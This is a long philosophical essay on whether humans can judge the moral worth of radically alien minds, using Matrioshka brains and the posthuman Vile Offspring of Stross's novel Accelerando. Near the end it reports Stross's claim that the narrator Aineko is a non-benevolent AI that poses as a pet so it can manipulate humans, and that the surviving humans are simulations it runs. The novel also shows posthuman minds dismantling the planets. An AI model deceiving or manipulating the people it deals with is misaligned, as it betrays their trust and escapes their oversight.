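# Judging the moral value of radically alien minds from a human standpoint

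## What are we asking when we judge an alien mind?

A radically alien mind is one whose ways of thinking, experiencing or valuing differ so much from ours that empathy and analogy are poor guides to it. Nobody has yet met a clear case. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman invited scholars to describe "the space of possible minds". RealClearBooks' *Conscious exotica* (2020) explains that this space includes other animals, life-forms that may have evolved elsewhere in the universe, and artificial intelligence. Moral philosophers also ask whether humans can tell what the stranger minds in that space are worth. Some of the examples they can consider are fictional. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, posthuman minds that the human characters call the Vile Offspring take over the inner solar system, and readers have to judge those minds from what Stross tells them.

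Suppose astronomers find a Matrioshka brain around a nearby star. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, described these as megascale computers that builders could arrange as shells around a star. The innermost shell would run on starlight, and each later shell would run on waste heat from the one inside it, until the last was almost as cold as interstellar space. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain*, estimates that the whole would do many orders of magnitude more computation in a microsecond than all the computers then on Earth did in a year. Stross commented under Schwitzgebel's post that, on Bradbury's design, it would presumably be a myriad of small computing nodes signalling to one another across the interior. The swarm the astronomers have found clears comets out of its way and outthinks all of humanity, but it has never answered a message, and nobody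 can interview it.

Schwitzgebel thinks that humans could still make decent guesses. A swarm that intelligent builders meant to last would need to detect threats such as comets, or else be tough enough to ignore them. It would probably do better to plan than to react by reflex. It would need some kind of memory and some way to check itself for damage and error. It would also have a fairly stable order of priorities and a record of how well things were going by those priorities. Its priorities beyond keeping itself running are much harder to guess, and his suggestions include seeding the galaxy with descendants, calculating digits of pi and playing endless variations of Pac-Man. He admits that the result looks almost human, and that this may be a failure of his own imagination. The guesses also no longer hold if the swarm lasts only because simple parts keep replacing broken ones without any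 plan.

### Three questions about worth

Someone who had guessed all of this correctly would know a lot about how the swarm works, but not whether it would matter if the swarm stopped functioning. That question combines three others: whether the swarm has moral standing, how well its life goes for it, and whether it is good that a world of such beings exists.

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers call such a being a moral patient, and many use the term "moral status" instead of "moral standing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has standing if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. For a utilitarian, that means counting the animal's interests when calculating which action is best.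 Other philosophers hold that we have reasons to act for the animal's sake that come before any such calculation and may conflict with its result.

Standing is easy to confuse with other reasons for treating something carefully. Stross advised against poking the swarm with a stick because it could turn its internal signalling beams into a weapon that evaporates planets hundreds of light years away. That is an excellent reason to leave the swarm alone, but for our sake rather than the swarm's. A stronger reason to help one being also does not show that it has higher standing. Some philosophers think that an adult human loses far more by dying than a rabbit does. On their view, there is much more reason to save the human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would be true even if the two had exactly the same standing.

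Disputes about what gives a being moral standing are largely about a few properties that humans have all at once. An agent is a system that uses information to pursue goals, and a moral agent is one that others can also hold responsible for what it does. The swarm is an agent if it plans how to deflect a comet. It is also highly intelligent if intelligence is, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Calling the swarm an agent or intelligent does not imply that it experiences anything. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being, a formula that Nagel (1974) made standard in *What is it like to be a bat?* Schneider (2015), in *Alien minds*, expects the most advanced alien civilizations to be artificial superintelligences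 and treats whether they would be conscious as a substantive question.

Consciousness may in turn come without feeling. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, and Shanahan, in *The Space of Possible Minds*, suggests that engineers might build something that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer. (Philosophers call an imagined being whose experience has no valence a Vulcan.)

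Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. Lin (2022) treats "well-being" and "quality of life" as other names for the same thing. The serenity of a Vermeer, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is a kind of goodness but not welfare, because it is not good for the painting. Welfare can also be negative, as in the life of someone in permanent agony. When the swarm records that its calculation of pi is ahead of schedule, the calculation is going well by the swarm's own priorities, but whether that makes its life go better depends on what welfare consists in. A theory that identifies welfare with getting what one wants might count the progress, while a theory that identifies it with pleasure would count it only if the swarm enjoys it.

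We can also ask how valuable the world containing the being is. Suppose a universe contains only a Vermeer. If a painting can have value without viewers, that universe has some value but no welfare. Most people would say that a universe containing only one person, whose life is good for that person, is better than an empty one. Yet everything of value in it is value *for* someone, and it is not obvious how to get from there to the claim that the universe is good, full stop. G. E. Moore concluded in 1903 that "good for me" adds nothing, because it can only mean that my pleasure is good or that my having it is good. If Moore was right, a question about the swarm's welfare is just a question about how much good the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he assumed what he set out to prove, which is that "good" is the only evaluative notion anyone needs. We keep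 the two questions separate here because people who care about posthuman futures ask both. *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (Holm 2017), for instance, examines the problems in deciding whether a posthuman future is one we ought to pursue, which nobody can settle by looking at a single life.

These questions can have different answers. Schwitzgebel imagines that the swarm might remember its makers by emulating them in such detail that the emulations have real thoughts and do not know what they are. It might make trillions of these people, run them for a minute and then end them. If they spend that minute in terror, they matter morally but their lives go badly. If the swarm instead made no emulations and had no welfare, nothing would go well or badly for it. But if it composed better music than any human has, a world with that music might still be better than one without it. Good lives do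 not guarantee a good world either, since a swarm that enjoyed every second of its existence might have got its building material by taking apart inhabited planets.

Welfare might even occur without standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not rule out that a plant's life can be good for the plant, and someone who accepts this may still doubt that we wrong a tree by felling it. A being may also have vastly more welfare than a human without having higher standing. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, therefore coin separate terms. A "super-beneficiary" is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, while a "super-patient" has superhuman moral status, so its pain would count for more than an equal human pain. They consider the possibility of super-patients more controversial.

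### How a mind can be alien

"Alien" also covers several different things, and they do not all cause the same trouble.

A mind can have alien senses. Most bats find their way by sonar, emitting high-frequency shrieks and using the echoes to detect fine differences in distance, size, shape, motion and texture. No human sense works like this, and Nagel sees no reason to suppose that sonar feels like anything we can imagine.

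Feelings could also be alien, at least in their range. Shulman and Bostrom argue that human evolution favored intense pains more than intense pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much per second. Engineered minds need not share this imbalance. Their pleasures could be as intense as our worst pains, and they might have forms of bliss or misery that no human brain can produce. This part of the argument is speculative, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge.

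Alien goals are easier to describe. The same paper mentions a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. Anyone can understand such a goal and check whether it has been met, but it is less clear whether meeting it does the mind any good.

The boundaries between individuals may not fall where we expect. A signal would take tens of minutes to cross the swarm, as a commenter on Schwitzgebel's post noted, so its designers would have to choose between one very slow mind and many fast processes that share their results after a delay. Schwitzgebel finds the second more natural if the aim is to maximize computation, and he sees no compelling reason to expect the swarm to be as unified as a human being. We know that a human being is one moral patient, but the swarm might contain one, billions, or no definite number.

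The last kind of difference is in speed and scale. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do and live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Builders could also copy them as easily as other software. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, observes that a chatbot of the early-2024 type produces its output piece by piece, and that an operator could halt it between two pieces for any length of time without changing what came next. A mouse running from a cat can't pause without changing what happens next.

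### Three limits on human judgement

When people say that we could never judge a mind like the swarm, they may mean that we lack evidence about it, that we lack the concepts to understand it, or that our standard for judging it is only a human one. More information would answer only the first objection.

We usually infer that another creature suffers by analogy with ourselves. Peter Singer's *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017) bases the analogy on a nervous system sufficiently like ours, behaviour like our responses to pain, and a common evolutionary origin, which makes it plausible that shared mechanisms work in similar ways. This evidence is weaker for creatures less closely related to us. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago, before there were any minds on Earth, so the case for octopus consciousness has to rest mainly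 on behaviour, such as solving new problems and learning by watching one another. An extraterrestrial would share no ancestry with us. The swarm also has no nervous system, and we may be unable to interpret its behaviour. Singer recommends giving a being the benefit of the doubt, with a discount for uncertainty, where there are reasonable grounds to think it can suffer. This policy guides how we act when we lack evidence, but it doesn't help us find out whether the being suffers.

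We might still get more evidence, however. The builders' plans would show whether the swarm has one memory or billions, and a reply to our messages would help even more. But we can't tell from the plans whether the swarm experiences anything unless we also know which kinds of machinery give rise to experience. With animals, analogy with ourselves partly fills that gap. To remove the evidence limit for the swarm, we would need both the facts about it and a well-supported theory of consciousness that applies to things so unlike us.

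The complaint about concepts comes from Nagel. He grants that bats have experiences and that we can describe them in outline, since bats presumably feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But he denies that we can get further. If I imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day, I learn at most what it would be like for me to behave as a bat does. I can draw only on my own experience when I imagine this, and learning more neurophysiology will not change that. Nagel argues that there is still something more to know by reversing the case. Martians with very different minds might be unable to form any conception of human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be us. We know they would be wrong because we have those experiences. He therefore accepts that there are "facts beyond the reach of human concepts".

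Shanahan rejects this picture for the extreme case. He imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society but completely inscrutable, and that we cannot conceive of encountering in a shared world. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he denies that there is a hidden fact about whether this entity is conscious. He argues that words like "conscious" get their meaning from the life humans share with one another, and do not apply where no such dealings are possible. In his diagram of possible minds, he puts the entity in the same corner as the brick, though for a different reason. He leaves the region of high consciousness and very low human-likeness empty and calls it the "void of inscrutability".

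If Nagel is right, the swarm may contain enormous suffering that we cannot describe, but if Shanahan is right, there is currently no such fact for us to miss. Nagel's Martian example shows that failing to conceive of an experience is no evidence that it is absent. It does not show that the swarm has any experience, because we know the Martians are wrong about us only from our own experience, and we have no such knowledge of the swarm. Shanahan's answer applies only while the entity remains truly inscrutable. If people found a way to live alongside such beings, he would expect a society-wide conversation about how to talk about them and treat them, and he hopes it would end in agreement.

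Belief and value, like consciousness, may be concepts that don't apply to some alien minds. Stross wondered whether consciousness is even relevant to something on the swarm's scale. In the discussion under Schwitzgebel's post, David Roden, author of *Posthuman Life*, described what he calls a hyperplastic being, one that can understand and rewrite its own structure to any degree. No inner state of such a being would reliably stand for a particular belief or value, because the same state could mean something else after the next rewrite. Roden concluded that it might be "some weird kind of agent" but that talking about its beliefs and values would probably be pointless. Schwitzgebel suspected that the argument works only against theories that treat beliefs as items stored in the head, and not against his own view that beliefs are dispositions. Roden conceded that the argument was unfinished.

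Now suppose we knew everything that happens in the swarm and had whatever concepts we needed to describe it. We would still have to decide which of those facts make its life good, or its world worth having, using a standard that humans developed for humans. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make a modest version of this point in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, where they say that it would not always be appropriate simply to apply current human norms to minds of a very different nature. For example, the norm against killing is based on the assumption that death is permanent, and it is unclear how it applies to deleting one of a thousand identical copies.

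The same difficulty affects theories of welfare. Some philosophers hold that satisfying a desire benefits you only if the desire is reasonable, so a man whose one ambition is to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns would not benefit from counting them. The mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars would presumably fail the same test. Philosophers dispute whether it is a prejudice to hold such a mind to a human idea of what is reasonable, or whether judging anything requires some such idea, and a complete description of the mind would not settle the dispute.

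## What does Accelerando say about its posthuman minds?

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) gives a far from complete description of its posthuman minds. The novel follows three generations of one family through nine linked chapters, and the family knows the Vile Offspring mainly by what they do to everyone else. The rest of the evidence comes from news bulletins that the narrator inserts between scenes and from an information sheet for refugees. Several of the passages that look most relevant are about other minds, from decades earlier.

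### The plot

Manfred Macx, the first of the family, is an inventor in the early twenty-first century who gives his ideas away. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, describes one of them, a network of unmanned companies that would take over the work of a state's economic planners. By the 2050s some corporations are self-aware, and the narrator blames these "corporate carnivores" for making the human species obsolete. ("Self-aware" may only mean that a corporation keeps track of itself, so the word doesn't tell us whether it feels anything.)

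Meanwhile a software copy of Manfred's daughter Amber has travelled nearly three light years to an alien communications router. She and her crew end up inside a Matrioshka brain whose builders have apparently vanished. Sentient corporations and scavengers now run it, and they try to use the newcomers as currency.

By the time the crew gets home, capitalism has collapsed. Its replacement, Economics 2.0, is a set of algorithms that allocates resources more efficiently than any system humans designed. Ordinary humans can't compete in it. Amber comes to think that this is a normal stage in the life of a star system, in which intelligent beings rebuild their planets as a Matrioshka brain and then their own economy wipes most of them out.

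In chapter 8, set in the 2080s, the Vile Offspring have taken apart most of the inner planets to make computers, and the half-built Matrioshka brain blocks so much sunlight that Earth's plants are starving. They will probably dismantle Earth next. A few million refugees live on continent-sized balloons in Saturn's upper atmosphere. The Vile Offspring keep sending them simulated copies of dead historical figures, and charities give these copies bodies. Amber runs for office on a plan to escape by starship and loses, but some people leave anyway. In the last chapter, humans live around a distant brown dwarf.

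### Passages that suggest rich minds

In chapter 5 the narrator announces that the solar system is "finally rising to consciousness". It is the 2040s, and eight in ten living humans have joined a civilization that runs largely on computers around the sun. This civilization contains minds a trillion or more times as complex as humanity, and a million human civilizations fit into a corner of it. Many of its members remember being human, so if people still have experiences after they move into a computer, the civilization contains a great deal of experience.

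But the minds of chapter 5 came before the Vile Offspring. In chapter 8 the narrator calls the latest posthumans "much more alien" than the generations of the fifties and seventies, and the chapter 5 minds are older than either generation. The line about "rising to consciousness" may also not be about experience at all. One chapter earlier, the narrator adds up the speed of all the processors in the solar system and remarks that it is still far from "fully awake". Waking up is a figure of speech there for having more computing power, and "rising to consciousness" could be one too. The narrator also admits in chapter 5 that nobody outside can really know what is going on inside, because there is far too much computation to follow.

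In chapter 6, the narrator calls Matrioshka brains "the pinnacles of sentient civilization", but this doesn't clearly show that they are conscious or admirable. The narrator is describing Matrioshka brains in general, at a time when the one around our sun has barely begun to form. Science fiction writers also often use "sentient" to mean intelligent rather than able to feel. The narrator has just mocked the word "pinnacle" too, saying that the human species has lost its place at the pinnacle of creation, or else of "teleological self-congratulation". The only Matrioshka brain that Amber's crew visits is a ruin that has outlived its makers.

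In a chapter 8 bulletin that names the Vile Offspring, the narrator calls the reader "little tapeworm" and explains that a tapeworm has about a thousand neurons and a human about a hundred billion. What happens among the Vile Offspring is as far beyond us as the logician Kurt Gödel's thoughts are beyond a worm. "Personality modules" with billions of times the processing power of a human brain form and dissolve in the cloud around the sun.

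This is good evidence that the Vile Offspring are enormously intelligent, but weaker evidence that they are conscious. The tapeworm's host is a conscious human being, and the narrator says that a lot goes on inside hosts, not all of it "under conscious control". If the comparison holds that far, some of what the Vile Offspring do is under conscious control. But Stross makes similar comparisons elsewhere with things that have no experiences. In chapter 5, the new minds' thoughts are as far beyond human imagination as a microprocessor is beyond a nematode worm. In chapter 9, Matrioshka brains are as incomprehensible to their posthuman ancestors as a nuclear missile is to an amoeba. All of these comparisons are about how little the simpler creature understands, so we shouldn't rely on them to infer what the more complex thing feels.

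The tapeworm passage matters more for the question of blame. The narrator lists antibodies alongside the "intelligence blooms" that are eating Jupiter's moons, and people don't decide to release antibodies. So the destruction of the planets might be more like an immune response than a plan, and perhaps no moral agent among the Vile Offspring ever chose it.

The Vile Offspring's interest in dead humans is the best evidence that they experience something. According to the narrator, they are exploring every possible human experience "from the inside out". The refugees' information sheet tells each simulated person that "weakly godlike" intelligences created them for the "introspective study" of someone who died long ago, and expelled them "after experiencing your life". Read literally, this means the Vile Offspring have had human experiences, if only secondhand. But whoever wrote the sheet was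 guessing. The writer lists the study of history, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery as possible motives, and admits that nobody knows which is right. The Vile Offspring could also have no experiences themselves and only record those of the people they simulate.

### Passages that suggest loss

In the same information sheet, the city warns newcomers that nobody can truly take part in Economics 2.0 without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery", but does not explain what the surgery removes. "Dehumanizing" could mean that the patient loses everything worth having, or only that the patient stops being human, which some characters would regard as progress. The city exists to protect minds of roughly human intelligence, so it has a reason to make the alternative sound unpleasant.

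Amber's son Sirhan is more specific in a chapter 7 speech that Marszalski quotes. He says that if you add the extensions a human being needs to take full advantage of Economics 2.0, you "break their narrative chain of consciousness" and replace it with a log of bids and requests between software agents. Sirhan grants that this is very efficient, but says the result "isn't a conscious human being in any recognizable sense of the word".

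Even this is open to several interpretations. The result might have no experience, like a philosophical zombie. It might be conscious but no longer human. Or each of the agents might have brief experiences that no longer join up into one life. We would judge these outcomes very differently, because in the first someone has in effect died, while in the last there may be many new moral patients where there used to be one.

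Marszalski sides with Sirhan and treats his view as Stross's own. He calls the novel a dystopian take on the future of human economic practices, and says that joining the new economy is suicidal from a traditional human point of view. He adds that posthumans who aim only at fitness might not mind becoming "all-work-and-no-fun demi-gods". In support, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that artificial evolution might leave no niche for humanlike minds.

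Sirhan is not a very reliable witness, though. The narrator mocks him as a young man who fancies himself a philosopher, and he is trying to prove that extraterrestrial superintelligence cannot exist. More importantly, both he and the information sheet describe what would happen to a *human* who joined Economics 2.0. By chapter 8 Economics 2.0 is becoming obsolete, because Amber's crew brought home a predatory alien corporation, the Slug, which set off an arms race inside it. The narrator says that only the name survives, as a label that humans use for dealings they don't understand. The Vile Offspring may never have had a human chain of consciousness to break, so what a human would lose by joining them doesn't show that they feel nothing.

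### Who counts as a person?

The novel is also full of disputes about moral standing. In the first chapter, Manfred gets a phone call from a stranger who speaks broken English, wants to defect and is frightened of losing its autonomy. He takes it for a leftover Russian spy program, hangs up and throws the phone into a canal. He later learns that the callers are lobsters whose nervous systems researchers have copied into a computer, and that they want to get away from humans. Manfred helps them, and the case sets a legal precedent for the rights of later artificial minds.

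In chapter 8, the narrator gives the human population of the solar system as either six billion or sixty billion and does not choose between them. The higher figure includes the split-off copies of posthumans and the simulated dead that the Vile Offspring are running. If these copies and simulations are moral patients, they make up most of the people in the solar system, and the Vile Offspring decide whether many of them continue to exist.

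The refugees' city has laws, so it has to decide who counts. It tells newcomers to register as citizens because the ability to ask for citizenship is one of its legal tests for sapience. Anyone who doesn't register may have their legal status challenged. The test is convenient for the city, but it is a strange way to find out who matters, since a human baby would fail it and a simple program that sends the right message would pass. The Vile Offspring could presumably pass too, but they have no reason to ask for citizenship.

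The city's other laws also differ greatly from our norms. It classes murder as stupid rather than illegal, because the killer has to pay for the victim's new body, but forcibly halting a software personality is highly illegal. The city tells simulated people that they have no moral right to the identity they remember and no claim on the original's property, but are otherwise free individuals. Sirhan thinks of them as forgeries. The city's view seems more sensible, because even a bad copy of Napoleon can suffer.

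### What Stross has said about the book

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, is a long set of excerpts from the novel. The essayist was looking for a detailed story in which AI advances gradually and no single system takes control, and thought *Accelerando* came close. In a postscript, the essayist writes that the novel is "deliberately unclear" about what goes on inside the Vile Offspring, and that we don't know whether they are conscious or have anything else that would make them morally valuable.

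The evidence above supports the claim that the novel is unclear, but it is harder to show that Stross meant it to be. At the start of the book he quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. Stross may have included the quote because he wanted to set such questions aside. But Dijkstra was talking about thinking, and someone who finds that question dull could still care whether a computer suffers.

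Stross replied to the essay that the book was a lot less optimistic than the essayist thought, and that the essayist had missed a key point about the narrator, Aineko, who appears for most of the novel as the family's robot cat. Stross explained that Aineko is really a powerful AI that has worked out that humans are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. He said that it "is not benevolent", and that the human survivors in the final chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons. The essayist admitted to having missed or forgotten this.

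If Stross is right about his own book, much of the evidence becomes less reliable, because the triumphant bulletins and the comparison of humans with tapeworms both come from Aineko. Aineko also runs the city that issues the information sheet. Even Sirhan's opinions may not be independent, because the narrator says his greatest insights all come from Aineko. We would be judging one kind of machine mind from another's account, and Aineko has good reasons to mislead us. Any particular passage may still be true, since a manipulator can tell the truth when it is useful, but readers who distrust Aineko have no other narrator to check it against.

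In his reply, Stross didn't say whether the Vile Offspring are conscious, and he neither confirmed nor denied that he had been deliberately unclear. He wrote that "human-style sentience" can't really survive in the future he imagined, and that the Vile Offspring outcompete humans and drive them almost to extinction. This leaves open whether the Vile Offspring have experiences of another kind. His remark that the survivors "aren't even themselves" is about their identity, and a simulation of Manfred that isn't Manfred might still be conscious.

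Stross's reply may also be an inexact guide to the text. In it, he wrote that by chapter 8 most of humanity is dead and the rest are refugees in the far corners of the solar system. But in the chapter itself, most humans with physical bodies still live on Earth. Philosophers also disagree about whether an author can add facts to a story after publishing it.

Stross's earlier remarks mostly fit the gloomy reading. On his blog in 2013 he wrote that *Accelerando* looks like a techno-optimist novel but horrible things happen in the background, and he called Aineko's cat body a sock puppet worn by "an abusive monster". A year earlier, in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow and Stross, 2012), he said that *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a novel the two wrote together, tested to destruction a set of ideas that he had written about "rather less critically" in *Accelerando*. So perhaps we shouldn't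 read every enthusiastic line in the earlier book as irony.

### How much the text settles

Since later arguments about the Vile Offspring depend on what Stross actually laid down, it helps to sort the evidence by how firmly the text supports it:

- Stross states, through his narrator, that the Vile Offspring are vastly more intelligent than humans, that they are turning the planets into computers, and that they simulate dead people. He also states that they are less openly hostile to humans than earlier posthumans were.
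- He implies that some of their activity is conscious and some of it automatic. He also implies that a human who fully joined Economics 2.0 would lose the kind of consciousness that humans have.
- "Vile" is a verdict by human characters. Amber uses the name while she is campaigning to flee from these beings, and the narrator borrows it. The information sheet calls them "weakly godlike intelligences" instead, and it uses the same term for Aineko. Sirhan's claim about the broken chain of consciousness is a character's verdict too.
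- He leaves open whether the Vile Offspring have experiences of their own, whether any of those experiences are pleasant or unpleasant, and how many individuals there are. He also doesn't say whether their lives go well for them, or whether their world is better than the one they took apart.

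## Can an author settle what a fictional mind is worth?

In *Accelerando*, Stross never tells readers whether the Vile Offspring have experiences of their own. The question may still have an answer, because stories leave out almost everything and readers fill in most of it without trouble. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* gives the example of Sherlock Holmes, who has two nostrils in Conan Doyle's stories without Doyle having to say so. In the same way, it might be true in the book that the Vile Offspring are conscious, or that they are not.

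### Filling in what a story leaves out

The best-known account of how this works is *Truth in fiction*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1978). He treats a storyteller as someone who pretends to report known facts. What is true in a story then depends on the possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) where someone tells the same story without pretending. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, all of these worlds have a detective in Baker Street, but in some he has three nostrils. If a claim had to hold in every such world, hardly anything would be true in a story beyond what its author wrote. Lewis therefore considers only the worlds that differ least from some background, and he offers two options for that background.

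One way to fill in what a story leaves unsaid is to use our own world as the background. A claim is then true in the story if and only if, among the worlds where the teller reports the story as known fact, some world where the claim holds is more like ours than any where it fails. Holmes has two nostrils because real people do, and a third would be a needless departure from reality. He takes longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington because Waterloo is farther away in the real London.

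The other background is the shared beliefs of the community where the story arose. We replace our world with the worlds that fit those beliefs, and the claim has to pass the same test from each of them. If everyone in that community thought the sun went round the Earth, it does so in their stories unless an author says otherwise.

With the actual facts as background, whether "the Vile Offspring are conscious" is true in the novel depends on what really produces consciousness. If any sufficiently complex computation produces it, the sentence is true, because a world where the Vile Offspring felt nothing would need different laws of nature for no reason. If consciousness instead requires a particular internal organization, the sentence is neither true nor false. Stross doesn't describe how the Vile Offspring are organized inside, so they have the right organization in some of the closest worlds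 and lack it in others.

Suppose instead that only living tissue can be conscious. Stross writes about software copies of people as if they have thoughts and feelings, so any world where his story is true already breaks this law, and the law doesn't by itself make the sentence false. We would have to decide whether the smaller change is an exception for copied human brains or a new law that lets other computers feel things too. It isn't clear how anyone could measure that. And since we don't know which theory of consciousness is right, we can't currently use this method even to find out whether the novel leaves the matter open.

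We can say more if we use shared beliefs as background. When Stross wrote the novel, between 2001 and 2005, his community of science fiction writers and readers agreed about nostrils but had no settled view on whether a computer could feel anything. The sentence is false in the worlds that fit their shared beliefs but where computers feel nothing, and its denial is false in those where computers feel something, so neither passes the test. The matter is therefore indeterminate in the novel, and would remain so even if scientists later proved that every machine of this sort is conscious.

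Using the actual facts as background seems to bring too much into a story, since a laboratory result in 2050 could then settle what happens in a novel from 2005. Using shared beliefs avoids this problem, but it makes the inner life of the Vile Offspring depend on what science fiction readers thought in 2005. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the question is what Stross's story contains, not what a real machine would feel.

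Other accounts don't clearly help. *Elusive Fictional Truth* discusses the idea that a story's unstated truths depend on how things typically are, but nobody knows what is typical of a Matrioshka brain. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, reject gaps altogether. They argue that every meaningful question about a story has a true answer, including how many hairs Holmes has on his head, and that we need such facts to explain how people judge reports of attitudes towards fictional claims. If they are right, the Vile Offspring either are or aren't conscious in *Accelerando*, but readers still have no way to find out which.

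### Where authors lose their authority

Stross could have ended the uncertainty by writing that the Vile Offspring are conscious. In *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, Weatherson (2004) observes that if an author says something is true in a story, we generally believe that it is and imagine it along with the rest of the story. Could Stross also have made it true, just by writing it, that the Vile Offspring were worth more than the humans they replaced?

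Readers sometimes struggle or refuse to accept claims as true in a story, especially moral ones. This is called imaginative resistance, and it is a well-known reason to doubt that an author can settle what a fictional mind is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the modern debate to a passage David Hume wrote in 1757. Hume said readers can easily put up with princesses who fetch water and kings who cook their own dinner, since these are harmless differences in custom. But when a poet described vicious behaviour without any sign of disapproval, Hume could not share the poet's feelings or enjoy the poem.

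In Kendall Walton's example, a narrator says that a woman called Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. We can imagine the killing and Giselda's approval of it, but most readers will not accept that the killing was right, even in the story. This raises the questions of why readers have trouble imagining the claim and why the author's word isn't enough to make it true in the story. These questions are separate, because someone who reads a plot summary of *Oedipus* can accept what happens in it without imagining any of it.

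Walton suspects that readers are *unable* to accept some of an author's moral claims. An act is right or wrong because of other facts about it, such as who dies and why, and perhaps we cannot conceive of these connections being different. Weatherson generalized this. If a claim can be true only in virtue of lower-level facts, and a story is about those facts, then some of them must make the claim true in the story. In his example, a driver named Craig shoots two people for arguing in the fast lane and holding up traffic. The narrator adds that Craig did the right thing, but nothing in the story could make this true.

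Tamar Gendler's early explanation was that readers are *unwilling*. We carry some things from stories into real life, such as a medical fact from a novel about doctors. When a narrator praises Giselda, we suspect that the author holds the same view about actual baby girls, and we don't want to adopt it. Gendler argued against the inability view with a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven. Readers can follow it by attending to different parts at different times, so we can imagine something even if it is impossible.

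### Facts from the author, verdicts from the reader?

These examples suggest that authors may stipulate any facts they like, but readers decide what is right, wrong or valuable. Some experimental evidence fits this view. In the first study in *Emotion in imaginative resistance*, 176 participants resisted the idea that harmful actions could be morally acceptable in a story's world, whatever the author claimed about those actions.

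Authors sometimes get readers to accept a moral verdict, and genre seems to matter. In *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) gave University of Michigan students a story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a magic mint leaf that binds her to him forever, and Zeus declares that this was just. The students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how easily they could imagine that the trick was okay, and whether it was morally right in the fictional world. Those who personally disagreed with Zeus tended to give lower ratings on both, with correlations of 0.39 for imagining it and 0.50 for accepting it as true in the story. A group of 33 students also said how familiar they were with Greek mythology. Those who were more familiar with it tended to give higher ratings on both, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.52. The researchers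 think that people who know these myths are more willing to accept that a god's command can make something right.

Correlations can't show that genre causes the difference, so the researchers ran an online experiment. Thirty American participants each read two short stories with nearly the same plot, in random order. The researchers introduced one as a police procedural, in which a Texas preacher in 2010 says that the youngest girl must die to bring back the light, and a mother named Mary hands over her newborn daughter. They introduced the other as an Aztec creation myth, in which a high priest demands the same sacrifice to renew the sun, and the mother is called Ixchel. Participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether the mother did the right thing in the world of the story, and whether she *believed* she did.

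The ratings for what the mothers believed were similar (5.60 for Mary and 5.93 for Ixchel). But the average rating for whether the mother actually did the right thing was 3.03 in the police story and 4.17 in the myth, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). So participants weren't just confusing what a character thinks with what is true in her world.

We shouldn't read too much into this result. A rating of 4.17 is barely above the middle of the scale, and individual answers varied widely, so the myth made people less resistant on average without convincing most of them. The researchers also didn't offer a "no opinion" option, so a 4 could mean a mixed judgement or no judgement. The stories differed in time and place as well as genre, though the researchers regard a story's setting as part of its genre. In an Aztec myth, the sacrifice may really renew the sun. If participants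 assumed that it did, they were applying their ordinary morality to an act with different consequences.

Readers can also accept a story's moral verdict because they don't think to question it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bradford Skow's example of *My Side of the Mountain*, a 1959 novel in which a fourteen-year-old runs away to live in a hollow tree. His father finds him months later, is impressed, and goes home without him. Skow didn't question the father's decision when he first read the book, but he thinks many readers would call it bad parenting if asked.

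The other half of the division also fails, because authors can't stipulate some non-moral facts. Weatherson doubts that we can imagine a story in which Don Quixote's favourite piece of furniture is a television that is just like an ordinary knife in every way. Stephen Yablo makes a similar point about a five-fingered maple leaf that the narrator calls oval. Kim, Kneer and Stuart concluded from their experiments in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance* that resistance depends on how weird a claim is, not on whether it is a value judgement.

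A better rule is that authors can stipulate anything that doesn't contradict the other facts they've given. Moral verdicts often break this rule, because we usually know a lot about what a character did and why. In Giselda's case we know enough to judge for ourselves. Kathleen Stock once suggested that we would accept the verdict if we learned that girls in Giselda's town inevitably grew up into unspeakable slavery. Critics reply that such stories contain what Weatherson calls an unspoken "that's all", so we shouldn't invent excuses the author hasn't given.

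The Vile Offspring leave much more room for unstated facts. If Stross had written that one of them was worth a million humans, a cooperative reader might take the verdict as a hint that it had a correspondingly rich inner life. If he had added that it differed from us only in calculating faster, many readers would reject the verdict.

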